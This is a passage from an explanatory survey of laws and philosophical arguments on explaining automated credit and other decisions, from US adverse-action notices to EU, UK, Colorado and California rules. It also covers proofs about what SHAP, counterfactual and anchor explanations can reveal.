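The two laws work well together for the toy bank's applicant, whose file shows somebody else's default. The notice mentions delinquent credit obligations. She orders her file, finds the default and shows that it belongs to a person with the same name, and the credit bureau removes it. She can do this without knowing anything about the model. But neither law requires the bank to reopen its decision, so she may have to apply again.

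### How a lender turns a score into reasons

This works only if the notice names the right factor. Suppose she applies to another bank, which adds up points for four factors and requires at least 60.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 15 | 18 | 32 |
| Debts relative to income | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 15 | 13 |
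| Recent credit applications | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 61 | 73 |

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The bank may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to either one.

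Compared with people who barely passed, she is 10 points short on length of credit history, 6 on debts and 3 on payment record. Many of those people also had blemished payment records, so hers is not much worse. Compared with the average of all applicants, she is 17 points short on payment record, 8 on length of history and 7 on debts. A bank that states two reasons would mention her payment record if it compared her with all applicants, but not if it compared her with the borderline group.

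Suppose the false default lowered her score by 20 points. Without it she would have scored 62 and received the loan. Whether the notice mentions the default depends on a comparison group she never sees and on whether the bank gives two reasons or three. The ban on omitting a principal reason does not guarantee that the default will be listed, because the bank uses these same methods to determine which reasons are principal.

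The calculation is at least simple, because each factor has its own points. If the total score is s₁(x₁) + … + s_d(x_d), her shortfall on factor j against all applicants is

average of sⱼ − sⱼ(xⱼ)

This is the SHAP share φⱼ with the sign reversed, if the method lets the other inputs vary as they do in the whole population. So for a points table, SHAP reproduces one of the bureau's two methods.

A complex model has no separate points for each factor, because the effect of one input can depend on another, as it does in the toy bank. A lender using such a model must choose a method for dividing the score among the inputs, and even within one method, LIME, changing a single setting changed the ranking of the toy bank's two inputs. The lender must also choose a comparison group and decide how to combine inputs. Ten inputs about card balances may each have a small share but together outweigh everything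 else. If the lender ranks them one by one, the notice may not mention card balances. The official interpretation gives no guidance on these choices, and its test of "substantially similar" results is hard to apply to a model that has no points to compare.

### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. Lenders therefore could not use an algorithm so complex that it prevented them from giving such reasons. In a footnote, the bureau warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which might not be possible for less interpretable models. This is close to Rudin's objection to such explanations, although the bureau did not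 ban black boxes or specify what validation would be sufficient.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample notices when the listed reasons did not accurately and specifically identify their own. In one of its examples, as summarised by the law firm BH Law PLLC, a lender using a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, and giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. An applicant who received that reason might send the lender her payslips, which would not address the concern about her profession.

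The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 as part of a mass withdrawal of guidance, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. The circulars advised enforcement agencies on how to read the law, and the law itself did not change. ECOA still requires specific reasons, and Regulation B and its official interpretation still require them to be accurate, so a lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone cannot comply.

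The withdrawal matters more for lenders that list reasons without checking whether they are right, because the bureau no longer tells them to validate their explanation tools. An applicant can sue under ECOA if the stated reasons are false, but to prove it she would normally need evidence about the model, which the notice does not contain.

### Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) extends a similar duty beyond credit. From 1 January 2027, it covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care organisations. It applies even when a person takes part in the decision, as long as the system's output was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome. The bill replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect.

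Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data. The person can then have inaccurate data corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a review by someone who has the authority to overrule the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not simply defer to the system. But the organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

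The statute does not mention principal reasons. In August 2026, the attorney general's office proposed adding them through the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under this draft, an organisation would break the law if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why its system influenced an unfavourable decision. This would restore the main principle of the withdrawn 2022 circular in Colorado and apply it to many more kinds of decision. If a reason was an inference about the person, such as her socioeconomic status, the organisation would also have to identify the inference and the data behind it.

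*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a revised draft of 6 October. The draft requires organisations to name each source of data, including individual data brokers, and to disclose a person's final score on request. Crenshaw argues that tracing every source may be impossible and that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. One score would reveal very little about a model with many inputs, but thousands of scores, together with the underlying data, could reveal much more. Those scores and data would also be valuable to an outside auditor.

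The October draft also presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the organisation could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and the applicant cannot produce that evidence. Germany's Federal Court adopted a similar presumption for credit scores the same month. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a hearing for 26 October, and the final rules are due before 1 January 2027.

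Colorado's law builds on the federal notice for refused loans. The August draft lets a lender use its ECOA notice if it adds the information about the system, the data and the applicant's rights. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so an applicant who receives a vague notice cannot sue over it under this law. In most cases, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation.

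California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, and they are closer to the European approach. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a person can ask how the system processed her information to generate its output, including the parameters and the output. The business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. The rules do not apply if a person with the authority to change the decision knows how to interpret the output and analyses it along with other relevant information.

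California's rules cover lending decisions, but the privacy statute they implement excludes personal information that financial institutions handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. People refused an ordinary bank loan will therefore usually have only their federal rights, and the rules are likely to help job applicants more than borrowers.

### The British reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles generally permit solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas Article 22 prohibited them with three exceptions. Strict conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

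The safeguards must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They resemble the EU's safeguards, with an express duty to inform her about decisions already taken. But the Act does not require the organisation to state its principal reasons. Anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so they could widen or narrow the group of people who have these rights.

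British law still entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". What this phrase requires is less certain, because British courts may take the CJEU's 2023 and 2025 rulings into account but do not have to follow them. A British court could decide that a credit bureau's score is not itself a decision, or that a general description of the model is enough.

The Consumer Credit Act 1974 separately requires a lender that refuses an applicant because of information from a credit reference agency to tell her so and name the agency. She can then obtain her file and have errors corrected. This resembles the American procedure, except that the lender does not have to say which entry in the file led to the refusal.

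### One refused loan under each law

Suppose a bank refuses the applicant a consumer loan by a solely automated decision, using a credit report that shows the default.

| Place | What she receives | What she can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| EU | On request, an explanation of the procedure and how the bank applied it to her data | Her data and the decision, with human review |
| US federal law | The principal reasons, and free access to her credit file | Errors in the file, and in court, missing or false reasons |
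| Colorado, from 2027 | The federal notice, with details of the system and its data sources | Other data the bank used as well, and the decision if a review is commercially reasonable |
| California, from 2027 | Usually only the federal notice | Usually the same as under federal law |
| UK | Information about the decision, its logic on request, and the credit reference agency's name | Her data and the decision, with human intervention |

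If the default is false, the American notice may be the fastest way for her to find the error. She can receive it without asking, it usually fits on a page, and it concerns facts she can check herself. A European explanation of how the bank weighs defaults would add little to her case.

If the default is genuine but the bank's model penalises it too heavily, the American notice is almost useless to her. "Delinquent credit obligations" would be a true and complete reason, and nothing in her file would need correcting. In the EU, and perhaps in Britain, she could find out how heavily the default counted. In both places she could ask a member of staff to consider why the default is a poor guide to her creditworthiness, for example that she missed the payments during a long illness and later repaid everything. In most of the United States she could make the same argument, but the bank would not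 have to consider it.

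## Arguments about whether explaining a model gives a reason for its decision

US and European laws mostly require decision-makers to tell a person which facts led to a decision. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether this information also justifies the decision, and whether the person can use it to contest the decision.

### Cause, reason and justification

Someone who asks why a bank refused her a loan may want to know the cause (what in the model produced her score), the reason (why that score warrants refusing her), or the justification (why the bank is entitled to apply such a rule to people at all).

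The toy bank can state the exact cause of its decision by giving the applicant its formula. She can then see that her score is 0.5, that a clean record would have raised it to 0.9, and that approval needs more than 0.6, but she still does not know why 0.5 is too low. The bank might answer that the score estimates her chance of repaying, and that it loses money on loans to people with a chance of 0.6 or less. That is a reason, and she could dispute it if an illness explained her missed payments. Even if the bank is right about her, she could ask why it may hold an old default against anyone forever. The answer depends on law and morality, which no explanation of the model covers.

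Taylor (2024) gives a similar example in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. A lender rejects a mortgage application and truthfully says that the applicant's lack of a long loan history made the difference. The lender might consider loan history because it shows how responsibly people use credit, or merely because it correlates with wealth. The second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality, but the applicant receives the same explanation in both cases.

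A true explanation can be the best evidence against a decision. In an example from Oxford Law Blogs (2018), an organisation makes a decision about a person because she belongs to a particular ethnic minority. She can contest the decision as discriminatory, and the organisation must then show that it may lawfully decide on that basis.

People can also have a reason without knowing the cause. Taylor cites Alex London's observation that doctors recommend many treatments on strong evidence although nobody can explain well why they work. A clinical trial can give a patient a good reason to take a drug whose mechanism is unknown.

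### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. To establish one, Vredenburgh has to show that the limit protects an important, widespread and threatened interest better than the alternatives would, and that nobody could reasonably reject it because of the burden it imposes.

Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as the labour market. Opacity threatens people's ability to do these things. For example, after Washington, D.C. introduced a proprietary model for evaluating teachers in 2009, teachers who lost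 their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

The argument that people need explanations, and not just evidence of wrongdoing, rests largely on the case of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs that he was qualified for and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence but without a lawyer for a father would not have complained, because they would not have known that using the test was objectionable. To see that, they would have needed to know why the employers considered the test relevant.

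The case supports a weaker conclusion than Vredenburgh draws. Behm's father acted on evidence, without any explanation from the employers. Free legal advice might therefore help people without a lawyer in the family as much as a statement of the employers' reasons would. Vredenburgh wants them to have both.

The proposed right would require decision-makers to state the relevant rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them, but not to explain how a model calculated a score. They would also have to say what tends to cause the outcomes they care about, such as what helps people repay loans. This would tell the refused applicant how to become a better borrower, which may differ from how to get a better score. In the terms used above, Vredenburgh asks mainly for reasons and justifications.

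Vredenburgh argues that explanations tailored to each person would be too expensive for decision-makers, while simple general ones might be useless to the people who receive them. Her answer is to explain the general rules behind decisions. The Australian government's system for detecting welfare overpayments suggests that this can work. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly sent debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without an individual explanation. Where rules are too hard to understand, Vredenburgh would give people free access to experts, similar to the caseworkers who help welfare claimants. An expert who sees many clients could also notice patterns that no single client could see.

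But the Australian method was a single line of arithmetic. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that approximate the model with simpler rules, and says such explanations are possible and cheap. Rudin's objection applies here, because the simpler rules must be wrong for some people. Vredenburgh accepts that a misleading simplification could give people an illusion of understanding. Vredenburgh would also prohibit some opaque procedures when the stakes are high and the decision harms people or denies them something they are entitled to.

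### Taylor's objections

Taylor starts from why people want explanations. They want to judge whether a decision was fair, to exert some control over their lives, and to find out whether a system harms society. For these purposes, an explanation has to identify a difference maker, a fact without which the decision would have gone the other way, and do so at the right level of detail. As the mortgage example shows, that sometimes means explaining why the fact made a difference.

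Taylor then argues that such explanations may be impossible to get. There may be no reliable way to identify the difference makers in a complex model. Models have no reasons of their own, and the company may have reasons but usually keeps them secret. If people could demand all this information, banks and public bodies would also face far more scrutiny than bank managers ever did, so the case for a right to it would have to be very strong. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

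The doubt about difference makers is partly technical, and Taylor calls it an open empirical question. A bank can find some difference makers for any model by running it on altered data, although this may not give the detail Taylor has in mind. Models do not have reasons, but this is a weak objection to a right to explanation, because laws place the duty to explain on banks, which do have reasons for choosing their models and thresholds. Banks' secrecy about those reasons is not a good objection either, because a right to explanation would exist to change that. Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it became more open.

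Judging outcomes also has a drawback, since evidence about a group does not settle an individual case. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

### Grote and Paulo's objection

Grote and Paulo object in *A Minimalist Account of the Right to Explanation* (2025) that most people could not use the explanations. As Huang and Grote summarise the argument in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), interpreting an explanation of a model correctly requires knowledge of both statistics and the field in question. Ordinary people can't be assumed to have this knowledge, so they are unlikely to understand a model's logic well enough to make real use of it. Grote and Paulo would rather have independent institutions establish that models are safe, as is done for medicines. The public would rely on these experts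 much as it relies on scientists.

Someone could accept all of this and still support Vredenburgh's proposal, because free experts would supply the missing knowledge. The two sides would then disagree about whom the experts should work for. An institution that approves models protects the public from bad ones. But a model that is right 95 percent of the time is still wrong about one person in twenty, and its approval gives that person no way to show that the model was wrong. An expert who works for the refused applicant could help her, but somebody would have to pay for one in every serious dispute.

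Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, also worry about burdening individuals. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people seem to have a remedy but get no substantive help. They would keep individual rights but give more attention to impact assessments and to agencies that act on people's behalf.

### Whether counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions

Counterfactual explanations seem to avoid several of these objections. They take little effort to produce and are easy for most people to understand. Huang and Grote examine whether people can also use them to contest decisions. They set a fairly low standard, under which the information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

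Counterfactuals work best against discrimination. If an employer's model would have given a man named Kenji an interview had he been white, he has a strong ground for demanding a review. The counterfactual only describes a cause, but society has already decided that race is not an acceptable reason, so Kenji does not have to argue that it isn't. Had Behm learned that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would still have needed to show that his illness had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work.

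However, Kenji may never receive the useful counterfactual, because many are true of the same decision and the program normally selects the one with the smallest change. If one more year of experience would also have been enough, the employer can truthfully tell him only that. Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves an unacceptable characteristic, even if another requires a smaller change.

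The number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of unacceptable characteristics, because characteristics can matter in combination. Suppose a model adds one point for being white and one for being a man, and a woman who is not white is rejected because she is two points short. Changing either characteristic alone would not get her an interview, but changing both would. If k characteristics are unacceptable and each has one alternative value, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

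Huang and Grote's next example concerns a model that is accurate overall but wrong about one person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the risk would not be high if he ate meat. This is sensible for most vegans, who tend to get less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to cause too much iron. The explanation correctly identifies the pattern that caused the prediction, but that pattern is a bad reason for the prediction in his case. He can object that it does not apply to him, but only if he knows about iron in vegan diets, its connection with fatigue, and his own illness.

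Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find plain data errors. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her that she needed a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, she could calculate that hers was already lower and discover the error. But the bank might give her a different counterfactual. Huang and Grote suggest that the bank instead ask her to confirm the data on file. If she finds an error, the bank can correct it and run the application again.

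They mainly propose letting people ask the model their own questions. Behm could have asked about his test result, then about his race. This would make it harder for a company to choose a harmless explanation, and people could use what only they know about themselves. The questions would have to be limited in number, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare such a person to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her habits but not which of them matters. They therefore recommend caseworkers, which would make counterfactual explanations much more expensive than they first appeared.

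All these cases except Behm's are hypothetical. They show that each kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. If most wrong refusals resemble Aisha's, access to the file would help more people than any number of queries to the model.

### A justification instead of a technical explanation

If technical explanations give only causes, the law could require a justification instead. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) proposes that lenders owe customers one. Górski draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judgment to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the judge's mood or the firing of neurons in the judge's brain. In Górski's view, explanation methods mostly describe the model's equivalent of that neural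 activity.

Górski also compares a credit score to an expert's opinion in court. Polish judges rarely depart from such opinions, but they are not bound by them and cannot justify a judgment merely by noting what an expert concluded. In the same way, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by pointing to a score.

A proper justification would set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, with an argument that both the customer and a supervisory authority could follow. Górski draws on European guidelines under which a company should say what categories of data it uses, why they are relevant, and how it uses the resulting profile to decide about the person. The company could keep the formula and its weights secret. Górski uses "justification" for both the reason for refusing this customer and the grounds for the bank's general rule.

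For the toy bank's applicant, such a letter might say that her file shows a default, that only half of past borrowers with her income and a default repaid, and that the bank lends only where it expects more than six in ten to repay. It would also name the law that allows the bank to consider defaults. She could dispute every part of this, and many people would find the letter more useful than a list of SHAP values. Górski reports that even lawyers were unsure how to interpret text in which explanation methods had marked the most relevant passages.

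But a bank can write a convincing letter about a decision it made on other grounds. Suppose its model ignores defaults and refuses an applicant because of her ethnicity, but she also has a default that would have justified a refusal. A letter about the default would contain a sound argument and conceal the discrimination. Górski mentions the 2016 Loomis case, in which an American court accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk score because the decision had a separate rationale. That rationale would not reveal whether the score had swayed the judge.

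The same problem affects the argument in *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust and contesting better than openness about the algorithm. Even if the applicant in the example understood why a refusal was correct, the bank would still have treated her unfairly. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) takes the more defensible position that people who want to contest a decision need to know both the rationale and how the system works. Somebody must be able to check that the model uses the rule stated in the letter, though the applicant could leave this to a court or an outside auditor.

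### The charge of a double standard

People often do not know what caused their decisions either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but when asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position. A loan officer who attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts may be just as wrong about the cause.

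Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, and that the kind of reasons we accept from humans should often be enough for algorithms too. Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an automated decision, and that supporters of such a right demand more justification for these decisions than for similar areas of policy.

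The charge does not apply to every version of the right. Vredenburgh's argument covers opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque models, and the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit applied to loan officers from the start. The charge has more force against demands for a complete account of a model's workings, because nobody could give a comparable account of a loan officer's brain.

A common reply is that people can question a human official and hold her to her answer. If she says she refused an applicant because his debts exceeded 40 percent of his income, and the next week approves someone with 45 percent, she has to point to a relevant difference or admit a mistake. Her stated reason constrains her later decisions even if she was wrong about her own motives. Vredenburgh notes that English law gives similar grounds for requiring officials to state reasons, which are that reasons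 help others predict future decisions and help people know whether they can appeal.

A bank that uses a model could be held to the reasons it gives in the same way, and in some respects more strictly, because it can run the same model on thousands of altered files, whereas a loan officer cannot decide last month's case again with one fact changed. If the bank says it refuses everyone with a recorded default, an auditor can test that claim directly, and for the toy bank it is true.

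With a complex model, the bank might state the 40 percent rule and the model might then approve the applicant with 45 percent. The bank could always find some difference between the two applicants' files. To be bound by its reasons, it would have to say in advance which differences count, or accept that any difference it cites will also apply to later applicants. It would also have to keep old versions of the model, because an updated one may no longer follow the reasons given last year. Human institutions also change their policies, but they usually know when they have.

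Above all, someone must be able to compare cases, but the applicant sees only her own refusal. In the Austrian case of CK, the court-appointed expert asked for the kind of material needed, other people's scores under the same rule. Without such comparisons, a bank could give each customer a plausible reason and never have to follow any of them.

Putting a member of staff in charge does not necessarily solve the problem. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) argues that people can explain decisions they make with the support of an opaque model if the model has the right role, but that decision-makers should avoid systems that reduce people to checking outputs. An employee who merely approves a refusal and then writes down a reason is in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

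### Which premises need facts

Argument alone can show that a true account of what caused a decision does not settle what the reason for it was or whether it was justified, because one clear example is enough. Better explanation methods will therefore not settle these questions, however faithful they become. Argument can also show that a justification needs some check against the model. Most of the other disagreements depend at least partly on facts.

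| Premise | Who relies on it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules can describe complex models accurately enough | Vredenburgh | Comparisons of the rules with the models' actual outputs |
| It may be impossible to identify reliably what made the difference in a complex model | Taylor | Tests of explanation methods on models whose workings are known |
| Most people cannot make real use of explanations | Grote and Paulo | Experiments in which people try to find and challenge errors |
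| Caseworkers can find grounds that people would miss | Vredenburgh, Huang and Grote | Results of disputes with and without such help |
| Customers can act on a justification more easily than on technical details | Górski | Experiments that compare the two |

Facts alone would not fully settle the disagreement between Vredenburgh and Taylor. Suppose that caseworkers reversed many wrong decisions, but that improving the models would cost less and prevent more wrong decisions than the caseworkers reversed. Vredenburgh could still hold that people are entitled to speak up for themselves, and Taylor could still prefer the policy with the better outcomes.

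## Proofs about what an explanation can tell its recipient

Several of the philosophers' disagreements depend on what a person could infer from an explanation under ideal conditions. Mathematicians can study this without an experiment by assuming that the bank is honest, the explanation method works perfectly and the recipient makes no mistakes in reasoning. If even this ideal recipient cannot draw a particular conclusion, a real applicant cannot reliably draw it either.

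### How an explanation narrows down a model

An applicant who learns that her income counted against her will probably conclude that the model would treat a similar file with a higher income more favorably. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it supports at least one conclusion about other files that the decision alone does not support.

Let F be the set of models that the recipient considers possible at the start, for example all decision trees. (A decision tree sorts people by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about their data.) The bank uses a model f from this set and gives the applicant, whose data are x₀, the score f(x₀). Once she knows her score, the remaining possibilities are

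F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

If she also receives the explanation E(f, x₀), they shrink to

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Almost every explanation excludes some models, but the excluded ones may differ from the rest only in ways that affect nobody. The definition therefore adds a test. Draw n other people at random, call this sample S, and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough n, there is some chance that it shortens the list:

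Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

The toy bank has only four possible files. Suppose the applicant knows that her score depends on income and defaults, but not how. She can infer nothing about the other three files from her score of 0.5. If the bank gives the counterfactual explanation that she would have received the loan without the recorded default, she can rule out every model that refuses people with sufficient income and a clean record. Such people exist, so the explanation is informative. Repeating her score as the explanation would have been perfectly faithful but uninformative.

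An explanation counts as informative even if it shows only how the model treats one person in a million, so an informative explanation may still be useless. The recipient of an uninformative explanation can't conclude anything for certain about how the model treats anyone else.

### Why explanations of complex models fail the test

Most banks record incomes and debts as exact amounts, so almost nobody else has exactly the values that a counterfactual explanation mentions. Günther and colleagues proved the following results for such data. The gradient in the first row lists how fast the score changes with each input at the person's own values.

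| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any function that has a slope everywhere | The slopes are limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP | Any decision tree | The tree asks at most a certain number of questions in a row |
| Anchor with a precision below 100 percent | Any decision tree | The tree asks at most a certain number of questions in a row |
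| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest one | Any decision tree, or any function that has a slope everywhere | The tree asks at most a certain number of questions in a row |

In the proof for gradients, suppose the bank tells the applicant that, at her current income, her score rises by 0.02 for each additional €1,000. Any other model that gives her the same score can be altered to match this slope without changing the score of anyone on a given list of other people. Since nobody on the list has exactly her data, a small zone around her data contains none of them. The alteration replaces the other model inside this zone with a piece of the bank's model and joins the two smoothly at the edges. Every combination of scores for these people that was possible before the explanation is therefore still possible after it.

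This trick fails if slopes cannot change abruptly. Suppose the bank also guarantees that the slope changes by at most 0.001 for each €1,000 of income. If s is the slope, β the limit on its change and t the additional income in thousands, the new score is at least

f(x₀) + s·t − ½·β·t²

With €10,000 more and everything else unchanged, the applicant's score would rise by at least 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, from 0.5 to at least 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.6. She can rely on this answer only because she has the guarantee as well as the slope.

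SHAP fails for a similar reason, although it takes account of people far from the applicant. A tree with unlimited questions can put each person on the list in a separate tiny compartment and still use its other compartments to produce the required SHAP values.

Two kinds of explanation remain informative even if the model could be any decision tree. If the bank guarantees that a counterfactual is the nearest one, the applicant knows that everyone closer to her than the counterfactual is gets the same decision. If an anchor has a precision of exactly 100 percent, she knows that everyone it covers gets the same decision. However, programs usually use shortcuts to find counterfactuals, which cannot guarantee the nearest one, and the anchor method accepts a precision of 95 percent.

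Günther and colleagues extended the negative results in the table to any finite number of explanations (for anchors, if the rules do not overlap), so collecting more explanations doesn't help. Adding a guarantee to the explanation does help. For gradients, it is enough to guarantee a limit on how much the slopes vary within a stated distance of the applicant's file, even if the model is erratic elsewhere.

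### What a SHAP value reveals about the direction of an effect

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether people can use a feature attribution to tell if raising an input would raise or lower the score. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the shares a method assigns to the inputs must add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference case to the person's data.

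Suppose an applicant uses some rule to convert her SHAP value for income into an answer. Let a be the probability of a correct answer that the rule guarantees for every model in which more income raises the score near her position, and b the same for models in which it lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

a + b ≤ 1

if the set of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

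The reason can be seen in a model whose only input is income, where the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 0.5 and the average is 0.3, her value is +0.2. Near her income, the score may rise or fall as income increases, and the average can be 0.3 either way because it also depends on the scores of people with very different incomes. The value of +0.2 is correct in both cases, so she cannot tell from it whether a higher or lower income would raise her score.

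Theorems like this concern the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular data sets, one of them about credit approval, and three image data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would. All the tested methods give the right answer if the model is linear.

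They recommend running the model again instead. To find out whether €5,000 more would get the applicant a loan, the bank can change one number in her file and look at the result. Broader questions take many more runs. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect whether small changes to ten inputs affect the score, with a success rate above 90 percent, and even this assumes a known limit on how fast the score can change. A bank can easily run the model that many times, but an applicant who is allowed only a few queries cannot.

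### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

If one explanation is not enough, a consumer organisation might collect thousands of refusal letters and check whether the explanations fit the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many letters it would need in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to hold. An anchor states both. LIME's rule is a linear formula, and its region is the neighbourhood where that formula approximates the model.

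The auditor sees a random sample of people, with their data, decisions and explanations, but cannot run the model. To check one person's explanation, she needs other people from the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one applicant in 100,000, an organisation with 10,000 other letters has about a one in ten chance of holding even one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also constructed cases in which a handful of people per region provide no information, so combining weak evidence from many regions does not solve the problem in general.

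The region an explanation covers can become extremely small as the number of inputs grows. In one artificial example with d inputs, any linear explanation either misdescribes at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. But some regions are large. The toy bank's anchor is that people with a recorded default are refused, and it covers half of all applicants, so a hundred letters would contain about fifty test cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors when the data are in a table with few inputs. Their framework does not cover SHAP, which has no definite region.

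They conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who could run it on files she chose could create test cases inside the region instead of waiting for suitable people to turn up. Even then, an explanation that fits its region could mislead people in other ways.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

All these results concern what the recipient learns about the model. Someone who contests a decision also has to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations cannot show this, even when the recipient combines them with correct knowledge of her own.

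A loan decision is normatively incorrect if it is wrong about whether the applicant would repay, and epistemically incorrect if it is wrong about what her correct data warrant. Freiesleben and colleagues also describe two weaker kinds of error, which concern people similar to the applicant rather than the applicant herself.

| What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|
| The decision misjudges the person's true situation | Relevant evidence that the model did not use |
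| The decision misjudges what the person's correct data warrant | Wrong data on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | A counterfactual explanation or anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| The model's estimate is inaccurate for someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

The errors in the last two rows are so common that they prove little. Most models are wrong about somebody in any neighbourhood.

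A model with one input shows how the weaker errors can occur without the stronger ones. Suppose the input, x, runs from 0 to 1 and equals an applicant's true probability of repaying. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank should approve everyone whose x is above 0.5. Its model instead estimates the probability as 2x for applicants with x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for those above, so the bank approves applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

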